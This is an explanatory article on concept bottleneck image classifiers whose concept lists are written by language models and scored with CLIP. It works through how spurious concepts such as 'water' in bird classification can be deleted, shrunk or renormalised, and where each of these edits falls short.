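# Deleting named spurious concepts from language-generated concept bottleneck models

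## How a list of phrases from a language model becomes a layer of an image classifier

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier with two stages. The first stage turns a picture into a list of scores, one for each named concept, such as "a red head" or "water". The second stage computes the label from those scores alone. Because each score has a name, a person can see which concepts drove a prediction and can edit the classifier by changing how much a given score counts.

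In the earliest concept bottleneck models, people supplied both the concept names and the labels from which the model learned its scores. Since 2022, researchers have built versions in which a language model writes the list of concepts and a vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, provides the scores. These versions need no human concept labels, and a user who finds that a bird classifier relies on "water" can delete that concept by name. How much of that reliance the deletion removes depends on where the "water" score comes from and which other scores are in the layer, and both depend on how the designers built the layer.

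### One bird, from pixels to label

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains how its bird classifier recognised a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker. A backbone, which is an ordinary image network, first turns the pixels into a long vector of unnamed features. A learned matrix then converts that vector into 211 concept scores. Each score is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, so a score of 4 for "a red head" is four standard deviations above the training average. The final layer is a table of weights with one entry for each pair of species and concept. To compute a species' class score, the model multiplies each concept score by its weight for that species, sums the products and adds a constant. It predicts the species with the highest class score.

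For this photograph, "a red head" contributed most to the right answer. The lack of a rosy breast also helped, because both scores and weights can be negative. To use invented numbers, a weight of 0.6 and a score of 4 for "a red head" would add 2.4 to the woodpecker's class score, and a weight of −0.3 and a score of −1 for "a rosy breast" would add 0.3.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the usual notation, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to $k$ concept scores and $f$ maps the scores to a label. Classifiers of faces and animals were already using named attributes as an intermediate step in 2009, but networks that map pixels straight to labels later overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that a bottleneck model could come close to the accuracy of these networks. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of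 200 bird species, their best version had an error rate of 19.9% in identifying species, against 17.5% for a standard network.

To learn $g$, though, Koh and colleagues needed the true value of every concept for every training image. For the birds, this meant 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knee X-rays in their other experiment, radiologists had assessed ten clinical features per image. The bird attributes were so noisy that Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label, even if the photograph did not show its wings. These datasets at least had concept labels, which training sets rarely do, as Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou observed in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Adding another concept also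 means going back through the images to label it.

### CLIP as a substitute for the labels

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), avoids the labelling. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in a shared space, and it was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N \times N$ possible image-text pairings, of which only $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the real pairs and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$, as the survey chapter in *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes. The trained model can then score any photograph against any phrase by encoding both and computing their cosine similarity.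 The score measures how well the phrase matches the image, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the named thing is in it.

### Label-free CBM

The woodpecker classifier is a Label-free CBM, a design that turns an existing image network into a bottleneck in four steps. The first step produces the names. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues sent three requests to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI:

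- one for the features that matter most in recognising the class
- one for the things that people usually see near it
- one for the broader categories to which it belongs

Each request included two worked examples of a good answer and was run twice, with the results pooled to reduce random variation. For "scuba diver", the first request returned phrases such as "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank".

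The second request asks for a class's surroundings, so it can introduce spurious concepts, which predict the label in the training data but should not decide it in use. The list for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes such as cat and truck, contained "a road", "a gas station" and "the sea", which probably came from this request. The bird classifier has just 211 concepts for 200 species because its list came only from the first request.

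The raw list is noisy, and five filters cut it down. The authors followed one freshly generated CIFAR-10 list of 177 phrases through all of them:

1. *Length.* Phrases of more than 30 characters go. Three did, one of them "white spots on the fur (in some cases)", which left 174.
2. *Similarity to a class name.* A phrase goes if its cosine similarity to any class name exceeds 0.85. The measure combines CLIP's text encoder with a second encoder trained on sentences. This took out ten phrases, including "a cat", "vehicle" and "animal" (too close to "dog"), and left 164.
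3. *Similarity to another concept.* Here the limit is 0.9. "The ocean" went because "the sea" was already there, and "a street" because of "a road". That left 154.
4. *Absence from the training images.* The authors average a phrase's five highest CLIP scores over the training images and drop the phrase if the average falls below a cut-off: 0.25 for the CIFAR sets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for the larger ImageNet and Places365. "A mechanic" and "passengers" went, and so, a little oddly for a dataset with horses and deer in it, did "legs". That left 147.
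5. *Projection quality.* This filter runs only after the scores exist. It drops a concept whose neuron matches the CLIP scores too poorly, with a similarity below 0.45. "A wheel" and "a house" were among the five that failed, leaving 142.

The CIFAR-10 model in the main experiments has 128 concepts, presumably from a different draw of GPT-3's answers. Oikarinen and colleagues picked the filter thresholds mostly by trial and error, looking for readable explanations. The filters hardly affect accuracy, but they do change the explanations. A CIFAR-10 model reached 86.56% with no filters and 86.26% with all five. Without the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters catch only close paraphrases, so "a red head" stayed in the concept list for a dataset whose classes include the Red-headed Woodpecker.

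The second step computes CLIP similarities between every training image $x_i$ and every remaining phrase $t_j$:

$$P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders. Column $j$ of this matrix contains one number for each training image and replaces the missing human labels for concept $j$.

Label-free CBM does not use these numbers directly as its concept scores. In the third step the authors learn a matrix $W_c$ that maps the backbone's features $f(x)$ to scores $f_c(x) = W_c f(x)$. They want each output of this layer, or neuron, to have the same profile over the training images as the concept it stands for. Let $q_i$ be the vector of scores that neuron $i$ gives to all the training images, and let $M$ be the number of concepts. The training minimises

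$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,i}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_i^{\,3} \rVert_2 \, \lVert \bar{P}_{:,i}^{\,3} \rVert_2}$$

The bar means that the vector has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Each term is the cosine similarity between two cubed profiles, hence the name "cos cubed", and lies between −1 and 1. Cubing gives most of the weight to images with extreme values. An image one standard deviation above the mean has the value 1 after cubing, while an image three standard deviations above it has the value 27. A neuron can therefore score high if its activations match CLIP's scores on the images where the concept stands out, even if the two differ on the many images in the middle.

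Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output neurons of a standard ImageNet network, where they knew each neuron's correct name. Averaged over four sets of probe images, cos cubed picked the right name 63% of the time, compared with 10% for plain cosine similarity. An existing measure, SoftWPMI, reached 77%, but it is not differentiable, so it can't be used in training by gradient descent.

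The fourth step learns the final layer while the backbone and $W_c$ stay frozen. With $y_i$ for the true label of image $x_i$, the objective is

$$\min_{W_F,\, b_F} \sum_{i} L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\big) + \lambda R_\alpha(W_F)$$

where $L_{ce}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification and

$$R_\alpha(W_F) = (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F \rVert_F + \alpha \lVert W_F \rVert_{1,1}$$

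is a penalty on large weights known as the elastic net. Its second part, the sum of the absolute values of all weights, pushes many of them to exactly zero, and with $\alpha = 0.99$ it makes up nearly the whole penalty. The authors tuned $\lambda$ until each class kept between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. In the ImageNet model 34,550 weights out of some 4.5 million are nonzero. They accept some loss of accuracy for this, since a dense final layer lifts the ImageNet model from 71.95% to 74.09%, but then the ten largest contributions explain almost nothing of a decision.

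The number of concepts grows roughly with the number of classes, because every class adds its own phrases:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy of Label-free CBM | Accuracy of standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 86.40% | 88.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 65.13% | 70.10% |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 74.31% | 76.70% |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 43.68% | 48.56% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 71.95% | 76.13% |

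### LaBo

At about the same time, *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, a bottleneck that also starts from GPT-3 but processes the text more and the scores less. LaBo prompts GPT-3 with five templates, covering what a class looks like and its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collects 500 sentences per class. T5, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 500 hand-annotated sentences, then splits the collected sentences into short concepts. For example, a sentence about a brown hen with a white chest yields "brown" and "white chest".

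Class names are removed from the concepts by string matching. If a concept contains the full name, a more general word replaces the name, so the leaves of "the orange dahlia" become the leaves of "the flower". If a concept contains all the words of the name in a different order, the whole concept is deleted, as happened to "a cake made of carrot" for the class carrot cake.

Far too many candidates remain, and LaBo keeps $k$ of them per class, 50 by default. For each class $y$ with candidate set $S_y$, it looks for the subset $C_y$ that maximises

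$$\mathcal{F}(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

The first sum rewards discriminability. A concept's share for a class is its average CLIP dot product with that class's training images, divided by the total of these averages over all classes. $D(c)$ is the negative entropy of these shares, $\sum_{y'} p_{y'} \log p_{y'}$. With only two classes, $D(c)$ is −0.69 for a concept that fits both equally and −0.33 for one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the second concept scores higher. The second sum rewards coverage. $\phi$ is the cosine similarity of two phrases in CLIP's text space, and the sum is high when every candidate, chosen or not, is similar to at least one chosen concept. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are tuned on held-out data.

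The function is submodular, meaning that adding a phrase to a small selection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger selection that includes the small one. If a submodular function also never decreases as the selection grows, repeatedly adding the phrase that helps most gives a result within a constant factor of the best possible selection.

The shares come from the training images, so the discriminability term favours whatever appears with a class in those images, even if it isn't part of the class. In a dataset of human actions, LaBo's top three concepts for "surfing" include "deep blue color" and a phrase about a spray of water.

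LaBo then scores the chosen concepts using only CLIP. If $x$ is the CLIP embedding of the image and the rows of $E_C$ are the text embeddings of the concepts, the scores are $g(x, E_C) = x \cdot E_C^\top$. This step needs no training, but it requires CLIP as the backbone, whereas Label-free CBM can use any image network.

What LaBo does learn is a matrix $W$ with one entry per class and concept. Before training, the entry for class $y$ and concept $c$ starts at a higher value if $c$ is one of the concepts selected for $y$, so the model begins with GPT-3's opinion of which phrases go with which class. This matters most when there are few images to learn from. A softmax $\sigma$, which exponentiates the entries and divides them by their sum, then normalises the matrix, and the prediction is

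$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{argmax}\big(g(x, E_C) \cdot \sigma(W)^\top\big)$$

It is not entirely clear whether the softmax normalizes the weights over concepts or over classes. Yang and colleagues write that they apply it along the concepts axis, which would make the weights of each class add up to 1. But their formula, $e^{W_{y,c}} / \sum_{y'} e^{W_{y',c}}$, divides by a sum over classes, which would make the weights of each concept add up to 1.

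On either reading, every weight in use is positive. In Label-free CBM, a concept like "a rosy breast" counts against a woodpecker, but in LaBo it can only count less for the woodpecker than for some other bird. An entry of zero in the raw matrix still produces a positive weight, because $e^0 = 1$, so switching off a LaBo concept requires zeroing its weight after the softmax.

Across eleven datasets, the normalisation raises average accuracy from 81.3% to 85.7% with all the training data, and from 52.7% to 63.0% with one image per class. Yang and colleagues also compare LaBo with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's unnamed image features. LaBo is 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the probe with one image per class, but 1.7 points less accurate with all the data.

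### Post-hoc CBM and its hybrid

The simplest of the early designs is the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. It represents every concept by a vector $c_i$ in the backbone's own feature space and scores an image by projecting its embedding $f(x)$ onto that vector:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert_2^2}$$

One version gets the vectors from labelled examples. For "stripes", it trains a linear classifier to separate images with stripes from images without, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the vector. These images need not come from the training set, so the training set doesn't need concept labels. The other version uses CLIP as the backbone and takes CLIP's text embedding of the word "stripes" as the vector. A sparse linear layer then turns the scores into classes.

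The second version scores images almost exactly as LaBo does, but takes its concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words, instead of a language model. For "cat", the database lists whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. The method uses five relations, such as having a part or being made of something, and produces 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. Although this is not strictly a language-generated bottleneck, it belongs with those models because its scores are computed the same way and because the paper that introduced it uses it to study what happens when people prune concepts.

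With concept names from ConceptNet, the model reaches 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.1% for a linear probe on the same backbone. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid version. They train the bottleneck, freeze it, and then fit a linear function $r$ of the raw embedding to correct its mistakes. The class scores become $g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x))$, where $g$ now stands for the final layer. The hybrid reaches 69.1%. It is no longer a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues, because anything the backbone encodes can reach the label through $r$ without passing through a named concept, and deleting a concept does not change $r$.

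| Design | Where the names come from | Where the scores come from | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | People who know the subject | Network trained on human concept labels | Learned from class labels |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, then five filters | Learned map from any backbone, fitted to CLIP similarities | Sparse linear layer, 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class |
| LaBo | GPT-3 sentences, split and selected | CLIP dot products | Linear layer started from GPT-3's class–concept pairs, with softmax |
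| Post-hoc CBM (CLIP version) | ConceptNet | Projection of CLIP image embeddings onto text embeddings | Sparse linear layer |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | As post-hoc CBM | As post-hoc CBM | As post-hoc CBM, plus a linear path from the embedding that skips the concepts |

### Later designs

GPT-3 and the first CLIP models are now outdated, and the bottlenecks built on them serve mostly as baselines for newer ones. Researchers have since replaced parts of the method, as two successors show.

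Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that training a bottleneck on CLIP's similarities makes its explanations of a network depend on CLIP and can import CLIP's biases. Their model, U-F²-CBM, does not use CLIP. They freeze a trained classifier and train a small network that maps its features into the space of an ordinary text encoder, so that the similarities between the mapped features and the class names reproduce the classifier's output probabilities. The concepts are the 20,000 most common English words, minus those too close to a class name. An image's score for a word is the similarity between the image's mapped features and the word's embedding. The weight between a word and a class is the similarity between their text embeddings, so the final layer needs no training.

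The other successor, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), returns to checking whether the named thing is in the picture. A language model still writes the concepts class by class, but an object detector, OWLv2, then marks which of them appear in each training image, and the image side of the model learns from these yes-or-no marks. A second concept layer, for text, turns a class name into a list of concept scores, which the model compares with the image's scores. The model therefore needs no stored table of class weights, and a user can type in a class it wasn't trained on. Shi, Yan and colleagues report that, with about five concepts counting towards each decision, the model averages 71.08% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.48 points above the strongest earlier design they tested.

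### Images with a known shortcut

Testing whether deleting "water" helps a bird classifier requires images in which water is known to mislead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such a set, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed birds from CUB photographs on backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene images. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land, so the background is an easy but unreliable clue. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

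A classifier that relies on the background is right most of the time, so average accuracy is not very informative here. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A standard network trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but the worst group fell to 6.7%. Their own training method minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, and combining it with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. This method requires knowing the group of every training image, which a user who deletes a bottleneck concept by name does not need to know.

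Waterbirds consists of composite images with a single shortcut. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) offers thousands of possible shortcuts in natural photographs. It sorts images from Visual Genome, where the objects in each image are tagged, into 12,868 sets over 410 classes. Each set is defined by a class and a context, such as cats with a sink or cats with a fence. Experimenters can train a classifier on some contexts and test it on others, and a distance between the sets indicates how hard the change should be. In one test, Liang and Zou trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using cats on sofas and beds, and then tested them on dogs on shelves. An ordinary classifier got 84% of these dogs right when the dogs in its training set came from contexts similar to shelves, but only 24%, well below chance, when they came from the most distant contexts.

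Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their pruning experiments from MetaShift. In the scenario they call table(dog), every training image of a table also shows a dog, and the test images show tables without dogs. This is a harder test than Waterbirds, whose training set includes at least 56 pictures of waterbirds away from water.

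## What deleting a concept means, and when a concept counts as spurious

A user who wants "water" out of a bird classifier can choose among several edits, which differ in how many classes and how many images they affect. Let $s_c(x)$ be the score of image $x$ on concept $c$, $w_{y,c}$ the weight of that concept for class $y$, and $b_y$ a constant for the class. In this notation, the class score is

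$$z_y(x) = \sum_c w_{y,c}\, s_c(x) + b_y$$

Each edit changes a different part of this sum:

| Edit | What the user changes | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion for one class | Sets $w_{y,c}$ to 0 for one class $y$ | One | All |
| Deletion for all classes | Sets $w_{y,c}$ to 0 for every $y$ | All | All |
| Shrinking | Multiplies $w_{y,c}$ by a factor between 0 and 1 | One or more | All |
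| Pruning with renormalisation | Sets $w_{y,c}$ to 0 for one class, then enlarges that class's other weights | One | All |
| Correcting a score | Replaces $s_c(x)$ for one image $x$ | All | One |

### Deleting for one class or for all

Yuksekgonul and colleagues delete concepts class by class and call this pruning. In their table(dog) scenario, where every training image of a table also shows a dog, they set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and leave the other four classes unchanged. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, remove a concept from the whole task instead. An expert marks each concept to keep or remove. This takes little of the expert's time, but as Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge, it does not account for a concept that is spurious for only some of the classes.

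Deleting a concept for one class is more precise, but it can leave some of the concept's influence. A prediction depends on the differences between class scores, so a concept stops mattering only when every class has the same weight on it. Suppose the waterbird class has a weight of 1.0 on "water" and the landbird class has −0.5. Each unit of "water" then favours waterbird by 1.5. Setting the waterbird weight to zero reduces this to 0.5, because the landbird weight is still −0.5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues edited only positive weights, for simplicity, so other classes kept any negative weights they had on the deleted concept.

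### Renormalising the weights that remain

Deleting a concept can cause a new mistake. For example, ignoring constants, a waterbird class might have a weight of 0.6 on "hooked beak" and 1.0 on "water". A photograph of a waterbird on a lake scores 1.0 on "hooked beak" and 2.0 on "water", so the waterbird class scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.6. The landbird class scores 0.9, so the model correctly picks waterbird. If the user deletes "water" for the waterbird class, its score drops to 0.6 and the model picks landbird. This happens because the model learned the beak weight of 0.6 when "water" also contributed to the score.

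To counter this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues enlarge the weights that are left. Let $P$ be the set of positive weights that the user deletes for a class and $R$ the set that remains. Each remaining weight becomes

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i \left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P \rVert_1}{\lVert w_R \rVert_1}\right), \quad i \in R$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The class ends up with the same total weight as before, so it is not at a disadvantage against classes that lost nothing. In the example, the factor is 1 + 1.0/0.6, or about 2.67. The beak weight rises to 1.6, the waterbird class scores 1.6 against 0.9, and the right answer returns.

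Total weight is only a rough guide to how large the weights should be, though. Here are three images, again with invented numbers, for each of which the landbird class scores 0.9:

| Image | "Hooked beak" | "Water" | Waterbird score before | After pruning | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 (right) | 0.6 (wrong) | 1.6 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 1.6 (right) |
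| Landbird on water, with a slightly hooked beak | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.42 (wrong) | 0.42 (right) | 1.12 (wrong) |

Pruning alone classifies the landbird correctly and both waterbirds incorrectly, and renormalising does the reverse. The beak score above which a bird counts as a waterbird is 1.5 after pruning and 0.57 after renormalising, and neither threshold is based on data about birds. The renormalising factor can also become very large. If the deleted weight is 1.0 and the remaining weights add up to 0.05, the factor is 21, and concepts that had little effect before now determine the class.

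The effect of deleting a concept also depends on what a score of zero means. In Label-free CBM, every concept score averages zero over the training images, so deleting a concept is the same as giving every image an average score on it. The formula for post-hoc CBM doesn't centre the scores this way. If "water" averaged 0.8 and had a weight of 1.0, deleting it would lower the waterbird score by 0.8 on average. A user could compensate by adding 0.8 to the class's constant. Renormalisation compensates by enlarging the other weights, which also makes the class more sensitive to the other concepts.

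Oikarinen and colleagues edit weights by smaller amounts. They look for an image that the model gets wrong although its concept scores seem right, and choose a concept that should separate the true class from the predicted one. Their ImageNet model took a hamper for a shopping basket, for instance. Since hampers are more often woven, they chose "made of rope or string". They then add $\Delta w$ to the true class's weight on the concept and subtract the same amount from the predicted class's weight. If the wrong class leads by $\Delta a$ and the user wants the true class to lead by $b$, the required change is

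$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2\, s_c(x)}$$

They typically set $b$ between 0.2 and 2. The same method could correct the classification of the waterbird on the lake after "water" is deleted. The landbird class leads by 0.3, so with $b = 0.2$ and a beak score of 1.0, $\Delta w$ is 0.25. This raises the waterbird class's beak weight to 0.85, a much smaller change than the 1.6 from renormalising.

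This method needs a labelled image, while pruning and renormalising need no data. It also needs a check on other images, because a changed weight applies to all of them. Five such edits to the ImageNet model corrected its predictions on 38 validation images and made its predictions on 17 others wrong.

### Correcting a score on one image

Koh and colleagues had already shown that a person can change the prediction for an image by overruling a concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues do this with a photograph of a strainer that their model classified as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. The image scored 2.70 on "a hat", and setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". But because the scores are standardised, a score of 0 means the average for the training images, not the absence of a hat. The model has no fixed value for absence, so a user who wants to record that there is no hat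 would have to choose some lower number.

This edit is appropriate when the score is wrong. With a spurious concept, the fault is usually in the weight, since the photograph really does contain water. Setting the "water" score to 0 might correct the prediction, but it would misdescribe the image, and the edit would have to be repeated for the next image in which a lake misleads the model.

### Weights that pass through a softmax

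In LaBo, the model of Yang and colleagues, the softmax turns even a raw weight of zero into a positive weight. Setting a negative raw weight to zero increases the concept's weight after the softmax.

How much weight the concept keeps depends on the direction of the softmax, which differs between the paper's text and its formula. Suppose the weights of each class add up to 1, as in the text, and the waterbird class has raw weights of 1 on "hooked beak" and 2 on "water". The softmax turns these into 0.27 and 0.73. Setting the raw weight on "water" to zero changes them to 0.73 and 0.27, so "water" keeps more than a quarter of the class's weight. Setting it to minus infinity would remove "water" and automatically renormalise the rest, raising the weight on "hooked beak" to 1.

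If the weights of each concept instead add up to 1 across classes, as in the formula, raw weights on "water" of 2 for waterbird and −1 for landbird become 0.95 and 0.05. Setting the raw waterbird weight to zero gives 0.73 and 0.27, which still favours waterbird. Setting it to minus infinity is worse, because landbird then receives the entire weight and water becomes evidence for a landbird. Setting both raw weights to zero does work on this reading, because each class gets 0.5 and a concept that adds the same amount to every class score cannot change which score is highest. A user can delete the concept on either reading by computing the softmax first and then setting the concept's weights to zero for all classes.

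### The argument for deletion

The arithmetic of these edits is not in dispute. The case for deletion rests on a stronger claim, namely that a classifier without "water" no longer relies on water and makes fewer mistakes where water is misleading. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. *Bottleneck.* Everything in the image that affects the label does so through the named scores.
2. *Faithfulness.* The "water" score tracks water.
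3. *No redundancy.* None of the remaining scores carries the information that "water" carried.
4. *Spuriousness.* Water should not count for any of the classes concerned, in any setting where people will use the classifier.
5. *Sufficiency.* The remaining concepts, with the weights they have after the edit, can tell the classes apart.

The bottleneck, faithfulness and no-redundancy premises together support the claim that the classifier has stopped relying on water. The claim that it makes fewer mistakes also requires the spuriousness and sufficiency premises.

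Each premise can fail separately. The hybrid post-hoc CBM violates the bottleneck premise by design, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues expect its extra path to retain some information about a deleted concept. If faithfulness fails, the user may have deleted a score that responded to something else, such as the colour blue. Enouen and Galhotra name two ways removal alone can fall short. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed one, which violates the no-redundancy premise. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it performs badly without it. This violates the sufficiency premise, as happened with the waterbird whose class score fell to 0.6.

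The weights alone are not enough to tell whether these premises hold. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a concept's weight may not reflect its causal effect, because concepts interact. A large weight on "water" is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that water in the picture drives the predictions.

Unlike the other premises, spuriousness mostly concerns things outside the model. Whether water should count as evidence that a bird is a waterbird depends on how birds live, how people photograph them and where the classifier will be used.

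### Co-occurrence, cause and useful context

Training data can show that a concept predicts the label, but not whether the model should rely on it once deployed. To help participants in their user study judge this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked them to remove concepts that "might hinder generalization" and suggested that it might make sense to zero those that seem "completely unrelated to the class". These are often the same concepts, but a concept can be closely related to a class and still mislead the model on new images.

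The dog beside the table is an easy case. A dog is neither part of a table nor a sign of one. The two appear together in the training images because the experimenters selected images that way, so the concept should be deleted.

We can judge whether a concept is spurious by how well its link to the class holds up when the photographs come from somewhere else. A duck photographed in a car park still has its beak, but it is no longer on a lake. This is a better criterion than keeping only the concepts that cause the class, because the direction of causation doesn't separate the beak from the lake. A hooked beak is a consequence of a bird's species, and in much the same way ducks are on lakes because they are ducks.

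Habitat is therefore real evidence about a wild bird, though less stable than anatomy. (The Waterbirds images are an exception, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the backgrounds, so water there reflects only the proportions they chose.) Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds in the training photographs have water behind them. Seeing water then multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19. If the figures are 70% and 20% where the classifier will be used, water multiplies the odds there by only 3.5. The learned weight is then too large, but a weight of zero would discard useful evidence.

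A linear classifier adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale. Since ln 19 is about 2.94 and ln 3.5 about 1.25, the weight on "water" should be roughly 43% of its learned value for these images, assuming that "water" is independent of the other concepts within each class. Shrinking the weight would therefore be better than deleting the concept. Deletion would be exactly right if water were equally common behind both kinds of bird. If water were more common behind landbirds, the weight would need to change sign, not just drop to zero.

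Several of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' scenarios depend on the setting in this way. In one, the training images show tables with books, and the test images show tables with dogs or cats. Others pair televisions with fireplaces, pillows with clocks, and forks with tomatoes. Books count as spurious in the table scenario because the test images no longer have them. But books do lie on tables in ordinary homes, so a classifier for photographs of living rooms could use them. Deleting the book concept could therefore improve accuracy on these test images and reduce it on the living-room photographs.

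Enouen and Galhotra leave this judgement to the expert, who may keep a nominally spurious concept that will work well in practice. They also mention that an expert can delete a sound concept to find out what the model would use in its place.

Some concepts are spurious for one class and essential to another. One task in the user study has the classes beach, bus, airplane, keyboard and bird. If a model for this task has the concept "sand", the concept should probably not help to identify a bird, but it is hard to recognise a beach without it. Deleting "sand" for all classes would make the model worse at recognising beaches. If it were deleted only for "bird", it would still add to the beach score in a photograph of a gull on a beach, and could change the prediction from "bird" to "beach". Class-level edits therefore can't stop a concept from affecting predictions on bird images while it still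 counts towards "beach".

The contrast can be even sharper across tasks. In another user-study scenario, snow is spuriously correlated with cars. In the Label-free CBM that Oikarinen and colleagues trained to recognise places, concepts related to snow and ice help distinguish a snowy mountain from an ordinary one. A list of forbidden concepts written for one classifier would not work for the other.

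A concept that names a real body part can also carry information about the background. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, show "orange legs and feet" among the leading concepts for a Forster's tern. The bird does have orange legs and feet, but they are hidden when it swims, so the concept will tend to score higher when the bird is standing somewhere dry. Its weight may then reflect both the anatomy and the background. If so, keeping the concept leaves some of the background's influence in the model, deleting it also removes a useful feature, and shrinking its weight reduces both parts by the same proportion.

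Some concepts in LaBo combine a feature worth keeping with one a user might want to delete. In Yang and colleagues' examples, the concept with the largest weight for the eared grebe describes black and white plumage "that is striking in the sunlight". A user can keep or delete the whole concept, but can't remove only the reference to sunlight.

### How context gets onto the list

Such decisions come up so often partly because of how the prompts are worded. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the things "most commonly seen around" each class, in effect requesting things that co-occur with the class.

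Concepts of this kind also receive weight. In the plots that Oikarinen and colleagues give for "automobile" in CIFAR-10, "a driving school" counts in favour of the class and "a feeder" counts against it. "A feeder" was presumably listed as something found near one of the animal classes. The plots don't show whether these weights make the model worse, and the weights may well improve it on CIFAR-10, because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

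Leaving out this prompt reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. None of LaBo's general prompts is about surroundings, yet one of the three highest-weighted concepts for the arctic tern is about its breeding grounds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. A photograph can't show where a bird breeds, although it may show ice or tundra.

For a dataset of human actions, Yang and colleagues used separate prompts, including a question about what can be seen when a person performs the action. The answers mix the action with its setting. The leading concepts for "long jump" include getting out of the sandpit, and those for "drumming" include sitting on a stool in front of a drum set. These concepts are reasonable to look for, since people usually do the long jump into a sandpit. A user who deleted every concept that describes a setting would make these actions harder to recognise.

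### Filtering out shortcuts before training

Removing shortcuts before they reach the final layer could spare users some of this work. The five filters in Label-free CBM aren't designed to do this, and "water" can pass all of them. Gong and colleagues add a filter aimed at shortcuts in their Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model via Representation Decomposition (PCBM-ReD), which finds its concepts in the image encoder instead of having a language model describe the classes from memory.

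The method first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each of CLIP's image embeddings from a small number of recurring directions. For each direction, Gong and colleagues collect the images that activate it most strongly. A multimodal language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, then describes the features in each image that would help identify its category. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts.

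DeepSeek-V3 then scores the candidate concepts. It is instructed to give high scores only to concepts that are visible in an image, discriminate between classes and are free of shortcuts, with background descriptions as an example of what to reject. Low-scoring concepts are removed, and an algorithm selects the remaining concepts whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings. Finally, the model approximates each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings, uses the weights as the concept scores and discards the rest of the image embedding.

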